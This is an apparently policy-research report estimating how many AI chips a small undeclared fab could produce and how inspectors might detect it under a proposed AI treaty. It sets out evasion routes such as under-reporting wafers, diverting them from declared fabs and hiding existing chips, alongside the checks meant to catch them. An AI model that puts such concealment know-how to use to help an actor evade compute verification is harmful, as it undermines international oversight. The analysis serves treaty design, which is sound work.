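A small fab's chips would need more power in the data centre to do the same computing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would use about 10 MW. The same computing would take roughly 34 MW with V100s and 46 MW with chips like Google's TPU. A state could supply that much, but the larger site would be harder to hide.

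The amount of networking needed grows with the number of chips. In the simplest training method, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. The chips combine their results after each step, and each chip sends and receives about the same amount of data however many chips there are. Eight V100s that replace one H100 therefore need eight connections, each about as fast as the H100's. A V100 also has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100, so engineers have to split large models among more chips, which adds traffic.

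Google's TPU would do much worse here because it has no direct links to other TPUs and reads its memory at about 1% of the H100's rate. It would rarely reach even the reduced speed in the table. A modern 28 nm training chip would need a better memory system and direct links to other chips, which would take up some of the area that the TPU uses for arithmetic.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes the assumptions of the 7 nm example, starting from the low case.

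| Assumption changed | H100-equivalents a month |
|---|---|
| None: 0.3 defects per cm², yield 14% | 3,800 |
| A die is worth 0.3 of an H100 | 3,400 |
| A die is worth 0.4 of an H100 | 4,600 |
| A quarter of the chips fail in packaging | 2,900 |
| 0.1 defects per cm², yield 52% | 14,000 |
| 0.5 defects per cm², yield 4% | 1,100 |
| 1.2 defects per cm², yield 0.04% | 11 |
| 1.2 defects per cm², but with dies of 100 mm² | Up to 10,000 |

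The result depends far more on defect density than on anything else. Plausible changes in defect density alter it by a factor of more than a thousand, compared with less than a third for plausible changes in the die's performance or in packaging losses. A density of 1.2 defects per cm² is plausible, since TSMC's first announced yield at 5 nm implies it.

Making smaller dies, as in the last row, is a way around this. About 640 dies of 100 mm² fit on a wafer, and 30% of them would work even at 1.2 defects per cm². If performance shrank in proportion to area, the working dies would together provide more computing than the low case. The real total would be lower, because each die needs circuits for memory and outside connections, and these don't shrink with it. Matching one H100 would also take about 20 such dies, which would need extra packaging and networking. Still, an actor who expects a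 poor yield can design for it, as Huawei apparently did by making the Ascend 950's dies smaller.

Output also rises in direct proportion to the number of wafers, so a fab twice the size would double every figure in the table.

### What else the chips need

The example starts when the process already works. SMIC took about three years to reach that point, and Rapidus has not reached it after four years.

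Memory could be as large a task as the processor. At four HBM stacks per die, as in the 910C, the fab would need 46,000 stacks a month in the low case and about 170,000 in the high case. A stockpile of a million stacks would last 6 to 22 months. If the actor made its own, each stack would need eight DRAM dies of roughly 110 mm². A wafer holds about 580 of these dies, and if half ended up in working stacks, the low case would require nearly 1,300 DRAM wafers a month, making the memory line larger than the processor line. Using phone memory, as the Ascend 950PR does, would avoid this but would be slower.

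Packaging takes less capacity. A piece of wiring silicon large enough for one die and its four stacks might measure 1,300 mm², and about 36 of those fit on a wafer. The low case would use about 320 of these wafers a month, less than 0.3% of the 125,000 that TSMC is aiming for. The wiring is also coarse enough for an old fab to make. The hard part is joining the pieces without breaking them, and SMIC's customers reportedly still lose a quarter of their 910Cs at this stage.

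Software determines how much of the computing an actor can use. The 40% utilisation in the training estimates is a good result on Nvidia's chips, whose software thousands of engineers have improved for years. OpenAI's GPT-3 run reached only about 20% of the V100's rated speed. At that rate, every training time in the example would double. A newcomer with its own chip design would also have to write the software that divides a model among thousands of chips and restarts the work when some of them fail.

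## What evidence there is that an undeclared fab would be found

A line that starts 1,000 wafers a month could produce enough chips in its first month of output for a training run that exceeds the strictest proposed limit, so inspectors would have to find it before then. Nobody knows how likely they are to succeed. No treaty has ever restricted fabs, and there is no public record of anyone trying to hide an advanced one from inspectors. The best evidence comes from what a fab consumes and from how other secret projects were discovered.

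### The traces a fab leaves

A fab rinses its wafers with ultrapure water, which it makes on site from a larger amount of ordinary water. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, puts a large fab's water use at up to 38 million litres a day. *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* (2025), which draws on Intel's reporting, gives a highest figure of about 50 million litres a day, for a site in Oregon.

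Comparable figures for pilot lines are hard to find, but we can make a rough estimate from older chips. *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025), a study of particle accelerators, gives 2.58 m³ of water and 361 kWh of energy for each 200 mm wafer. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area. Suppose an advanced process also needs four times as much per square centimetre, because it has many more steps. A fab starting 1,000 wafers a month would then use:

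- Water: 2.58 × 2.25 × 4 × 1,000 = about 23,000 m³ a month, or 760,000 litres a day
- Electricity: 361 × 2.25 × 4 × 1,000 = about 3.2 million kWh a month, or 4.5 MW on average

The factor of four is a guess, but it fits the figure for large fabs, since 38 million litres a day would then be enough for about 50,000 wafers a month, a plausible output for a fab of that size. The electricity figure is probably too low, because clean-room fans have to run even when few wafers are being made. A range of 5 to 15 MW seems reasonable.

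| What a fab needs | Large commercial site | Small or pilot line | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room on a floor that barely vibrates | About 160,000 m² (TSMC's first 5 nm site) | About 12,000 m² (imec, shared by several programmes) | Deep foundations, cooling and exhaust equipment |
| Water | 38–50 million litres a day | About 0.8 million litres a day | Water supply and wastewater |
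| Electricity | About 220 MW for 50,000 wafers a month | 5–15 MW | A steady load day and night |
| Bulk gases and about 500 chemicals | Often a gas plant next door | Smaller deliveries of the same products | Regular purchases from a few suppliers |
| Immersion scanners | Dozens | One or two | Sales records, service visits, spare parts |
| Experienced staff | About 2,200 (TSMC in Arizona) | Roughly 1,000 (Rapidus) | Experts who change jobs or disappear from view, leaks |

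The small line would be physically easy to overlook. It would use about as much water as 5,000 people at 150 litres each, and its clean room would fit in a large warehouse. Its flat electricity demand wouldn't stand out much either. Koopmanschap and Barten list other customers with similar loads, including cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously. Intelligence agencies have ways to detect underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that these may not show what the space is for.

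A fab's purchases reveal more than its building does. Besides its scanners, the line would need hundreds of other machines, many from a few companies, and a continuing supply of parts for them. It would also need regular deliveries of photoresist, which has a short shelf life. An order for immersion photoresist from a country with no known advanced fab would be very hard to explain, but the same order from China would reveal little, since dozens of known fabs there buy the same products. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

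The scanners pose a similar problem. If Chinese fabs have at least 340 immersion machines, as Hindustan Times reports, the two a small line needs are about 0.6% of the total. Inspectors would have to account for nearly every machine to notice that two were missing. By contrast, a single sale to a country that had never bought one would raise suspicion.

Memory orders might reveal the fab even if the fab's own purchases didn't. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggest monitoring high-bandwidth memory as well as processors. If it made chips to Huawei's design, the small line would need about 46,000 stacks of this memory a month, and only three companies make it in volume. An actor with its own memory fab, or one willing to use phone memory, would avoid this check.

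### Three routes to secret production

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how inspectors could catch secret chip production. Baker imagines a treaty under which states declare all their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, then works through the ways a state could cheat, three of which involve making chips.

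| Route | Checks that Baker proposes |
|---|---|
| A declared fab under-reports what its declared machines produce | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; monitoring of the materials the fab buys; continuous monitoring of what leaves the site |
| A declared fab contains undeclared machines | Inspections to look for such machines; comparison of the building with its declared layout, to find secret rooms; monitoring of purchases and of everything that enters or leaves |
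| A state builds an undeclared fab | Satellites and other national intelligence; monitoring of suppliers' sales; challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice |

The operator of a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month could hide 1,000 of them by under-reporting the total by 2%. Inspectors would take the gap for ordinary error unless their instruments were more accurate than that. The 1,000 wafers would also take up little room, because fabs carry wafers in boxes of 25 and these would fill only 40 boxes.

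Physical signs are almost useless for finding undeclared machines in a declared fab, because the site already has the power, water, chemicals and staff, so someone has to go inside. Baker suggests comparing buildings with their declared layouts, as nuclear inspectors do, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes the same check for hidden rooms in data centres. The number of visits should be manageable, since fewer than 20 fabs make advanced AI chips, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020.

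An undeclared fab is harder to check than a declared one because inspectors must first work out which building it is in. Once inside, they would recognise it immediately by its machines. Suppliers' records would help most in finding the building, provided the treaty covers the suppliers too. If Aishengna, the state-backed company in Shanghai, builds about 20 immersion machines in 2027 as planned, inspectors would need to count them at its factory, because ASML's records wouldn't include them.

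### What researchers have concluded

Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that regulation with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. This is a judgement, made in a note in a long table of verification methods, with no calculation or past case to support it. It also concerns a whole supply chain, which is much more than one hidden fab that gets everything else from a declared industry. Elsewhere they argue that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert production for years, unless very capable AI systems help someone find another way to make chips. But tracking EUV machines would already miss a 7 nm line that doesn't use them.

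Koopmanschap and Barten are more definite that a covert fab for frontier AI chips would be too big and complex to build today, but they don't give a minimum size or measure how visible a fab is. For data centres, they do cite a test of how reliably software could pick out known sites in satellite pictures. The estimates for a 1,000-wafer line suggest that their argument about size is weaker than the one about complexity. Complexity would probably stop most actors, but China already has engineers and machines that can make 7 nm chips.

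They also expect a covert fab to be easier to detect than the data centre it would supply. This is plausible if the treaty's limit is so low that a few hundred chips could exceed it. At higher limits the data centre may be easier to detect, because a year's chips from the small line would draw about 86 MW, several times what the fab itself would use.

Baker considers the system as a whole reliable and rates some combinations of checks as at least 90% likely to catch each attempt. That figure is also an estimate, and the list of highly reliable checks doesn't mention undeclared fabs separately. AI Futures Project has tried to model covert AI projects more generally. In *additional research for plan a*, it describes "substantial uncertainty" about the results and says many of its team had different intuitions.

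None of these researchers thinks a hidden fab would be easy to build. But they rely on much the same facts about ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

### How Huawei's fabs and the Shenzhen laboratory came to light

The closest thing to a test is the network of Chinese fabs linked to Huawei. Bloomberg reported on it in 2023, Nikkei Asia also covered it, and a US House committee later wrote to the Secretary of Commerce about it. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues published a partial chart of how the companies are related and satellite pictures of several sites. One picture shows Pengjin, a start-up free to import nearly all advanced equipment, building a clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the US Entity List.

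Outsiders exposed the network quickly, but it was probably already buying on a very large scale when Bloomberg's report appeared. Patel and colleagues estimate that its spending on foreign equipment rose 27% in 2024 to $7.3 billion, which implies about $5.7 billion in 2023.

This is only weak evidence that outsiders would find an undeclared fab. Nobody hid the buildings, and the companies were registered and they bought openly from foreign suppliers. Outsiders had to work out who controlled the companies and what they meant to make. A party cheating on a treaty would have more reason to hide the site. Patel and colleagues also concluded that the US government should assume it can't control what a machine is used for once it is in China, because a fab can pass it to a neighbour. A seller's records can therefore show that a country has a machine without showing where it is.

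Finding a fab doesn't reveal what it produces, either. Patel and colleagues knew where SMIC's fabs were but seem to have overestimated how many of Huawei's AI dies came from them. SMIC's 7 nm process went publicly unnoticed for about a year, until TechInsights took apart a chip that was on sale.

The EUV laboratory in Shenzhen is a better example of deliberate secrecy. Reuters reported on its prototype in December 2025, most of a year after the team finished it and about six years after China began recruiting foreign chip specialists. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier. The project became public because people who knew about it talked to reporters. A laboratory with one large machine should be easier to hide than a fab, which needs hundreds of machines and constant deliveries.

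### Hidden nuclear plants found early and late

Nuclear weapons programmes provide a longer record. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, which checks the declarations. Under its original system, the IAEA focused on declared sites, and Baker finds that it failed to detect secret nuclear facilities built by Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The table gives approximate starting dates for four cases, including the uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

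| Site | Work began | Outsiders identified it | Years | State of the project by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | First machines running |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | Under construction |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Nearly complete |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | By 2009 | 2–3 | Under construction |

Inspectors uncovered the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme only because Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers than usual. American aircraft had bombed one of the programme's main plants during the war, reportedly without knowing what it was for. American officials later said that satellite pictures had shown a puzzling building in Syria by 2005, but that they recognised it as a reactor only in 2007, with the help of photographs from inside. Israel bombed it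 that September, before the IAEA had heard of it.

An Iranian dissident group made Natanz public in 2002, though Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence had told the IAEA first. Iran declared Fordow to the IAEA shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because it had learned that their intelligence services knew. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities. In three of them (Iran, North Korea and Syria), it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The IAEA's routine procedures did not lead it to the site in any of the four. Inspectors looking for a fab would probably depend on such tips too, and the accused state could dismiss the tips as disinformation.

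TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years to go from a decision to volume production, even with every supplier's help, and Rapidus has not reached volume production after four years. If outsiders were as quick as they were in Iran, they would find a secret fab well before it made useful numbers of chips. If they took as long as they did in Syria, they might find it only once it was running. If they took nine years, as in Iraq, they would almost certainly be too late to find it before then. Four cases are too few to give a probability, and Iraq's is a poor guide to the present because the IAEA only began using satellite images in the 1990s.

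After Iraq, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that lets its inspectors visit almost any location, with some conditions. No state is known to have built or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or weapons material while it had the protocol in force. That may mean the protocol deters cheating, but it also means the protocol has hardly been tested. Even with this access, the IAEA can be slow to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 states with both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

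Governments have to decide how much doubt of this kind they can accept. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. An article in War on the Rocks points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

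### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, sometimes from outside the building, and identify in a laboratory. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Fabs do release fluorinated gases, some of which stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years, and scientists have detected a treaty violation from air measurements before. In 2019 they traced a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, mainly to two provinces in eastern China. But those emissions were thousands of tonnes a year, and the measurements didn't identify a factory. A small fab would release far less, in a region where legal fabs release the same gases.

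A secret fab would also be less incriminating than a secret nuclear plant. States seldom have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear plant, but fabs make chips for cars, phones and washing machines, and a company might keep a new one quiet for commercial reasons. Even inspectors inside the clean room could have trouble telling whether an immersion line was making 28 nm or 7 nm chips without examining its masks or wafers. They also couldn't track the main raw material as they track uranium, because silicon is so common.

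We can be fairly confident that few states have built nuclear weapons without anyone knowing, partly because weapons deter enemies and bring prestige only if others know about them. Baker uses this to argue that the public record is reasonably complete. The argument doesn't carry over to chips, because a state with a secret fab would gain nothing by announcing it. The absence of known secret fabs would therefore be weaker evidence that none exist than it is for nuclear weapons.

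The nuclear comparison understates the chance of finding a fab in one respect. Suppliers of advanced chipmaking equipment are more concentrated than suppliers of uranium and enrichment equipment, so an unusual order for a scanner is more likely to reach someone who will report it than one for enrichment equipment. This advantage shrinks as Chinese toolmakers improve.

Whether an undeclared fab is found also depends on how hard governments look. Intelligence agencies have watched for nuclear plants for decades because everyone has seen what the weapons do. Baker notes that some of the risks from AI are more speculative, and agencies that don't take them seriously won't spend much on finding fabs.

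### The people who would know

In several of these cases, people with inside knowledge did more than satellites to reveal the activity. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff are likely to be effective, including for chip production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says whistleblowers could still expose AI development that is spread over many small data centres. The same should be true of a small fab, because it needs hundreds of trained people even if its building is unremarkable.

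A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose 1,000 people know about the fab for five years, and each of them independently has the same chance, p, of revealing it in any one year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^(1,000 × 5)

If p is one in 1,000, the probability that the fab comes to light is over 99%. At one in 10,000 it is 39%, and at one in 100,000 it is 5%. Nobody has measured p, and it surely varies between countries. Rewards and safe ways to report would raise it, while harsh punishment or telling most of the staff a cover story would lower it. People's decisions also aren't independent, since one arrest can frighten everyone else.

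Inspectors could also monitor where experts work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people know enough to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and they suggest checking that these people aren't working on secret national projects. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov used a similar clue in 1942, when he suspected an American bomb project partly because leading physicists in the United States had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

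Looking for experts who have left their jobs should work best against a small country, which would have to hire most of its experts from TSMC, Samsung, Intel or SMIC, where colleagues would notice them leaving. It would work less well against China, which has many more engineers to draw on. Liang Mong Song's team at SMIC had more than 2,000 engineers in 2020, and China has trained many more since, so a few hundred could move to another site without their absence being obvious.

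## What independent fabrication does to a treaty built on the supply chain

A state with its own chip industry can run its fabs openly and still escape a treaty's most convenient penalty, being cut off from chips. How much this weakens the treaty depends on what role the supply chain plays in it.

### What the draft treaties ask for

The most detailed text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. Article VI sets the rules for chip production:

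- Inspectors track every new AI chip from the fab through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre, and they track its memory too. A plant they can't track stops making AI chips.
- The coalition normally approves sales of AI chips between parties.
- It makes no such presumption for chipmaking machines. Each sale needs the consent of both the United States and China, which consider whether the buyer might divert the machine or leave the agreement.
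- Non-parties should expect a refusal for both. Parties also need permission to sell them ordinary chips made at 28 nm or better.
- The Council may cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no party can stockpile them for a breakout.

Article VI's rule on machines has a gap because it lets parties freely trade equipment for non-AI chips, and the same immersion scanner can print both 28 nm chips for cars and 7 nm chips for AI. The draft leaves the exact list of equipment to an annex. If the annex classified machines by the buyer's stated use, a party could collect scanners much as SMIC's unlisted fab collected tools under American export controls.

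Most other proposals contain less about chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that six would track chip production. Only two, the MIRI draft and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would restrict exports of fab equipment or cap production. Four of the eight, including Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, set limits on training. The table's last column uses the earlier estimate that one H100 does about 10^21 FLOP a month.

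| Proposal | Forbids training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Monitors or licenses clusters above | H100s that would reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | 83 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | 830 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s | 83,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | 83,000 |

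The strictest limit, 10^24 FLOP, is very low compared with what a fab can make. At a yield of 14%, a box of 25 wafers from the example 7 nm line holds about 290 working dies, equivalent to 96 H100s. If all the dies survived packaging, they could perform more than 10^24 FLOP within a year. Exceeding 10^27 FLOP in a year would take almost 22,000 wafers. Every box therefore has to be accounted for under the lower limit, whereas sizeable errors could be tolerated if the limit were 10^27 FLOP.

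### Counting chips and withholding them

Supply-chain chokepoints help a treaty in two ways. They simplify verification, because inspectors at a few plants can count nearly every new AI chip. They also help with enforcement, because the parties can refuse to supply a state that stays out or leaves. These two functions are easy to conflate while TSMC makes nearly all the chips.

A Chinese chip industry that operates openly would damage enforcement first. Suppose China joins the treaty and lets inspectors into SMIC's fabs, CXMT's memory plants and the factories that package Huawei's chips. Counting chips there is no harder in principle than counting them at TSMC, though it takes more inspectors. But if China later stops cooperating, the other parties can't withhold the chips, because they never supplied them.

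China would still lose something if the other parties cut off its chip supply, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than China wants for running AI services. But Huawei already makes enough for a training run that the treaty forbids. The United States also already restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, so a cutoff would be a weaker threat.

Outsiders could withhold other supplies, such as photoresist, spare parts and high-bandwidth memory. China imports almost all of its immersion photoresist and can't stockpile it for long, so an embargo could hurt fairly soon. This pressure weakens with every supplier that China replaces. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes a supply chain that is gradually splitting into an American-led half and a Chinese half. Governments will therefore be able to withhold less the longer they take to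 agree on a treaty.

The loss of enforcement could then weaken verification. Inspectors can enter a country's fabs only if its government lets them, and access to chips is one reason for it to agree. The notes to the MIRI draft present the freedom to make and own AI chips, without a hostile response from other states, as an incentive to join. A state that can already make the chips gains only the absence of a hostile response.

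That leaves coercion, which Article XII of the draft allows in the form of "protective actions" against anyone who seems to be building superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes, though parties should normally try sanctions first. Known fabs would be easy targets because they are large, fixed and so delicate that dust can ruin their output. But unlike refusing to sell SMIC a scanner, striking its fabs in Shanghai would risk a war between nuclear powers.

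Koopmanschap and Barten consider control over new chips technically achievable today, partly because authorities could halt production at any fab they can't track. They leave open how states should respond to a violation, which is the main difficulty when a fab's government refuses to stop it.

### What each kind of actor would do

China is the most important large state that could stay outside a treaty, and it could keep making chips as it does now. The SMIC dies in this year's Ascend 950s are equivalent to about 540,000 H100s, more than six times the number needed to exceed the loosest limit in a year. China would already have this capacity when the treaty began, so the treaty's parties would have no time to respond through the supply chain. The MIRI draft assumes that China is a founding member, so its only provisions for this case are its general embargo and threat of force.

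A large state with no advanced fab is in a much weaker position. TSMC and Rapidus needed more than four years with every supplier's help, so an embargo on machines would probably hold such a state back for longer than that. Its fab would also be easy to detect during construction. But the embargo would have to include Chinese toolmakers such as Aishengna, or the delay would last only until Aishengna had machines good enough to export.

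A party that cheats in secret could build an undeclared fab or divert wafers from a declared one. Diversion is faster because the fab already exists, and the other parties might have only the few months between the wafers going missing and the chips being finished to respond. A new fab would give them several years, minus the time they took to notice it. In both cases the treaty needs inspections at short notice. The draft's weakness is that it requires consensus in the Executive Council for each challenge inspection, so China or the United States could block any inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft names as its model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote to stop it.

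The draft also lets the United States and China each use their own intelligence services to verify compliance. These services would help find suspicious sites, but they might not be able to confirm what was inside. If they couldn't, a government would have to either accept the uncertainty or attack a building that might make only ordinary chips, such as those used in washing machines.

A party that withdraws can use whatever it has built lawfully. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must give up or disable, under supervision, its large AI chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. A government planning a breakout is unlikely to comply. The notes to the draft say that barriers to withdrawal are hard to maintain and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions.

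The notes also mention technical barriers, such as chips that stop working unless several states keep approving them. But a state with its own fab could leave this lock out of the chips it makes. Such locks also don't exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives controls built into chips its lowest grade for readiness, meaning they lack even working prototypes.

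We can estimate how long the other parties would have. Suppose a fab makes r H100-equivalents a month and each chip joins the forbidden training run as soon as it is finished. The number of chips at work then grows steadily from zero, so on average half of the final number have been running. After t months, the total is:

FLOP = ½ × r × 10^21 × t²

The next table gives the time needed to reach each limit. It includes a fab starting 20,000 wafers a month because that is the most that Patel and colleagues assumed SMIC would give to Ascend chips. Both fabs have the low yield from the earlier example. The last column is for a party that makes no new chips but already has 100,000 H100-equivalents.

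| Limit | 1,000 wafers a month | 20,000 wafers a month | Existing stock of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 weeks | 5 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2 months | 2 weeks | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 22 months | 5 months | 10 months |

These times start when the first finished chips arrive. An idle fab would need perhaps another three or four months to process its first wafers, and memory could delay it further. Engineers also can't add chips to a run every day without interrupting it. Even so, a state with SMIC's capacity could plausibly exceed the loosest limit in less than the 12 months' notice the draft requires.

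At the lower limits, the party's existing chips are the greater danger. The draft's notes discuss getting rid of all AI chips and the plants that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That estimate seems too long for a country whose engineers ran a 7 nm fab until recently, unless the treaty also stopped the country from getting new machines.

A small state or private group would have no reason to build a fab, which would cost billions. According to the draft's notes, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the 83 H100s that could exceed the strictest limit in a year would cost roughly $2.6 million. The other parties might have only months between the purchase and the violation, and they would need ownership records and resale checks to notice the purchase.

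### Chips that already exist

Cheating states could hide existing chips instead of building a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million more are in China, and 3.4 million belong to other owners, some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If each of those is equivalent to an H100, the example fab would need about 21 years to make as many.

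Some advanced AI chips are probably already outside monitoring. The notes to the MIRI draft estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China. A government could leave some of these off its declaration when the treaty began, and so have undeclared chips without having to make any.

An actor that made its own chips would still have to hide the data centre. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling towers look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 m². At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, software found every data centre above 10 MW in satellite pictures and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. With active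 concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000.

Chips from an independent fab would be somewhat easier to detect while they are running. The 7 nm chips in the earlier example use about 1.8 times as much electricity as H100s for the same amount of computation, so a site would reach 10 MW with only about 5,600 H100-equivalents.

For the first years of a treaty, then, hidden chips look like a bigger problem than hidden fabs. This could change if the treaty lasted for decades, as the MIRI researchers think it might have to. Hidden chips wear out, while a fab can keep making more. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips and half of them fail every five years. After about two years, a secret line starting 1,000 wafers a month would have made more chips than were left in the stock. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the treaty begins,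 provided that controls on new chips work. If a secret fab were running, inspectors would have to keep searching.

Better records would make the first search easier. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, points out that manufacturers commonly burn a permanent identifier into each die, often with the wafer it came from and its position on that wafer. He proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of identifiers. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the chips, but it would make any later change to the list detectable. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips they had found with the number TSMC had made.

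The proposal would need few resources, but it depends on Cankaya's inference that TSMC has kept such a list. Inspectors could use the list to learn how many chips were missing but not where they were, and it covers only chips that TSMC made. It could still help expose other fabs, because a chip that wasn't on the list might have been made elsewhere.

### What could repair the treaty

The obvious remedy is to make China a founding party and put inspectors in its fabs, as the MIRI draft proposes. Chinese inspectors would need access to American plants too, so both sides would give up some secrecy. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, would need a special arrangement. The draft suggests copying the nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese sites although Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

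The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative finds that many possible AI agreements are about as verifiable as older agreements on sensitive information and dual-use resources. It also warns that a method that works for harmless data may be impractical for state secrets. Chipmakers, too, guard their processes closely. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) concludes that no single technique is enough to verify how a fab makes its chips. It suggests several layers of checks, carried out by neutral third parties and strictest for the most critical chips.

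A harder problem is what China would have to give up. Article VIII of the draft bans research into better ways of making AI chips, partly to stop anyone from developing a process that inspectors can't monitor. TSMC would have to stop near 2 nm, but China would have to stop near 7 nm and accept an American veto over its imports of better machines, a kind of dependence it has worked for more than two decades to escape. The other parties could offer China foreign AI chips in return, which would be safer than machines because inspectors can monitor the chips and they wear out. But China would have to trust future American governments to keep selling them.

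The parties could also monitor every toolmaker and the most important materials. The draft's notes suggest starting with EUV machines, memory, logic dies and packaging. That list should also include immersion scanners, since SMIC makes its AI chips with them. Inspectors would have to visit Aishengna and SMEE as well as ASML and Nikon, and register the hundreds of immersion machines already in Chinese fabs. Barnett and colleagues rate restrictions on equipment and materials as needing significant effort to work in practice. Much of the burden would fall on companies that make ordinary chips, because they buy the same machines and photoresist. The main objection is that toolmakers in countries outside the treaty would not have to report anything.

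Production caps would slow the growth of each party's stock of AI chips, and so slow a breakout. They would also make the chips scarcer and more expensive for permitted uses. But a cap on AI chips doesn't limit the capacity to make them. SMIC makes phone processors and AI chips on the same kind of line, so it could comply with a low cap for years and switch production to AI chips the day China left the treaty. To prevent that, the treaty would have to cap all advanced wafer production, which would affect every company that sells phones or computers.

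A complete halt to new AI chips, which Barnett and colleagues call a chip production moratorium, would be simpler to check than a cap. They see no technical obstacle to watching for new fabs or confirming that a fab has shut down, but they expect inspecting a working fab to take significant effort. They think rival states could verify the moratorium independently "with ease", and that one side might impose it alone as a last resort.

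Halting AI chip production would deprive the parties of new chips for permitted uses, which is why the MIRI draft lets production continue. Verification may also be harder than Barnett and colleagues suggest, because phone-chip fabs would stay open and someone would have to check what they made. SMIC's progress weakens the case for a halt without China even more, because Huawei would become the world's largest producer of AI chips if the United States and its allies stopped making them.

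A halt also would not affect existing chips. At 10^21 FLOP a month each, 20.2 million H100s could do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP a month, 20 times the loosest limit. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without control over existing chips, though they say this depends on how soon governments act. Chipmakers have added to the stock since then.

Whatever the parties do about fabs, they would have to keep lowering their limits as algorithms improve. The notes to the MIRI draft cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, after five years developers could match a run of 10^24 FLOP with about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft starts to monitor training. After two and a half years, a single H100 could achieve what 16 H100s do now.

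The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council must agree to the change. It also bans research that would make training more efficient. Such a ban interferes with ordinary science and would be hard to verify, because a few researchers with common hardware can sometimes make progress.

Lower limits would at first bring more fabs within the treaty's scope, including the 28 nm plants that make chips for cars and appliances. China has many such plants, so inspectors would have far more sites to cover there. If the limits kept falling, a few graphics cards from ordinary computers would eventually be enough for a violation, and no control over fabs could prevent it.
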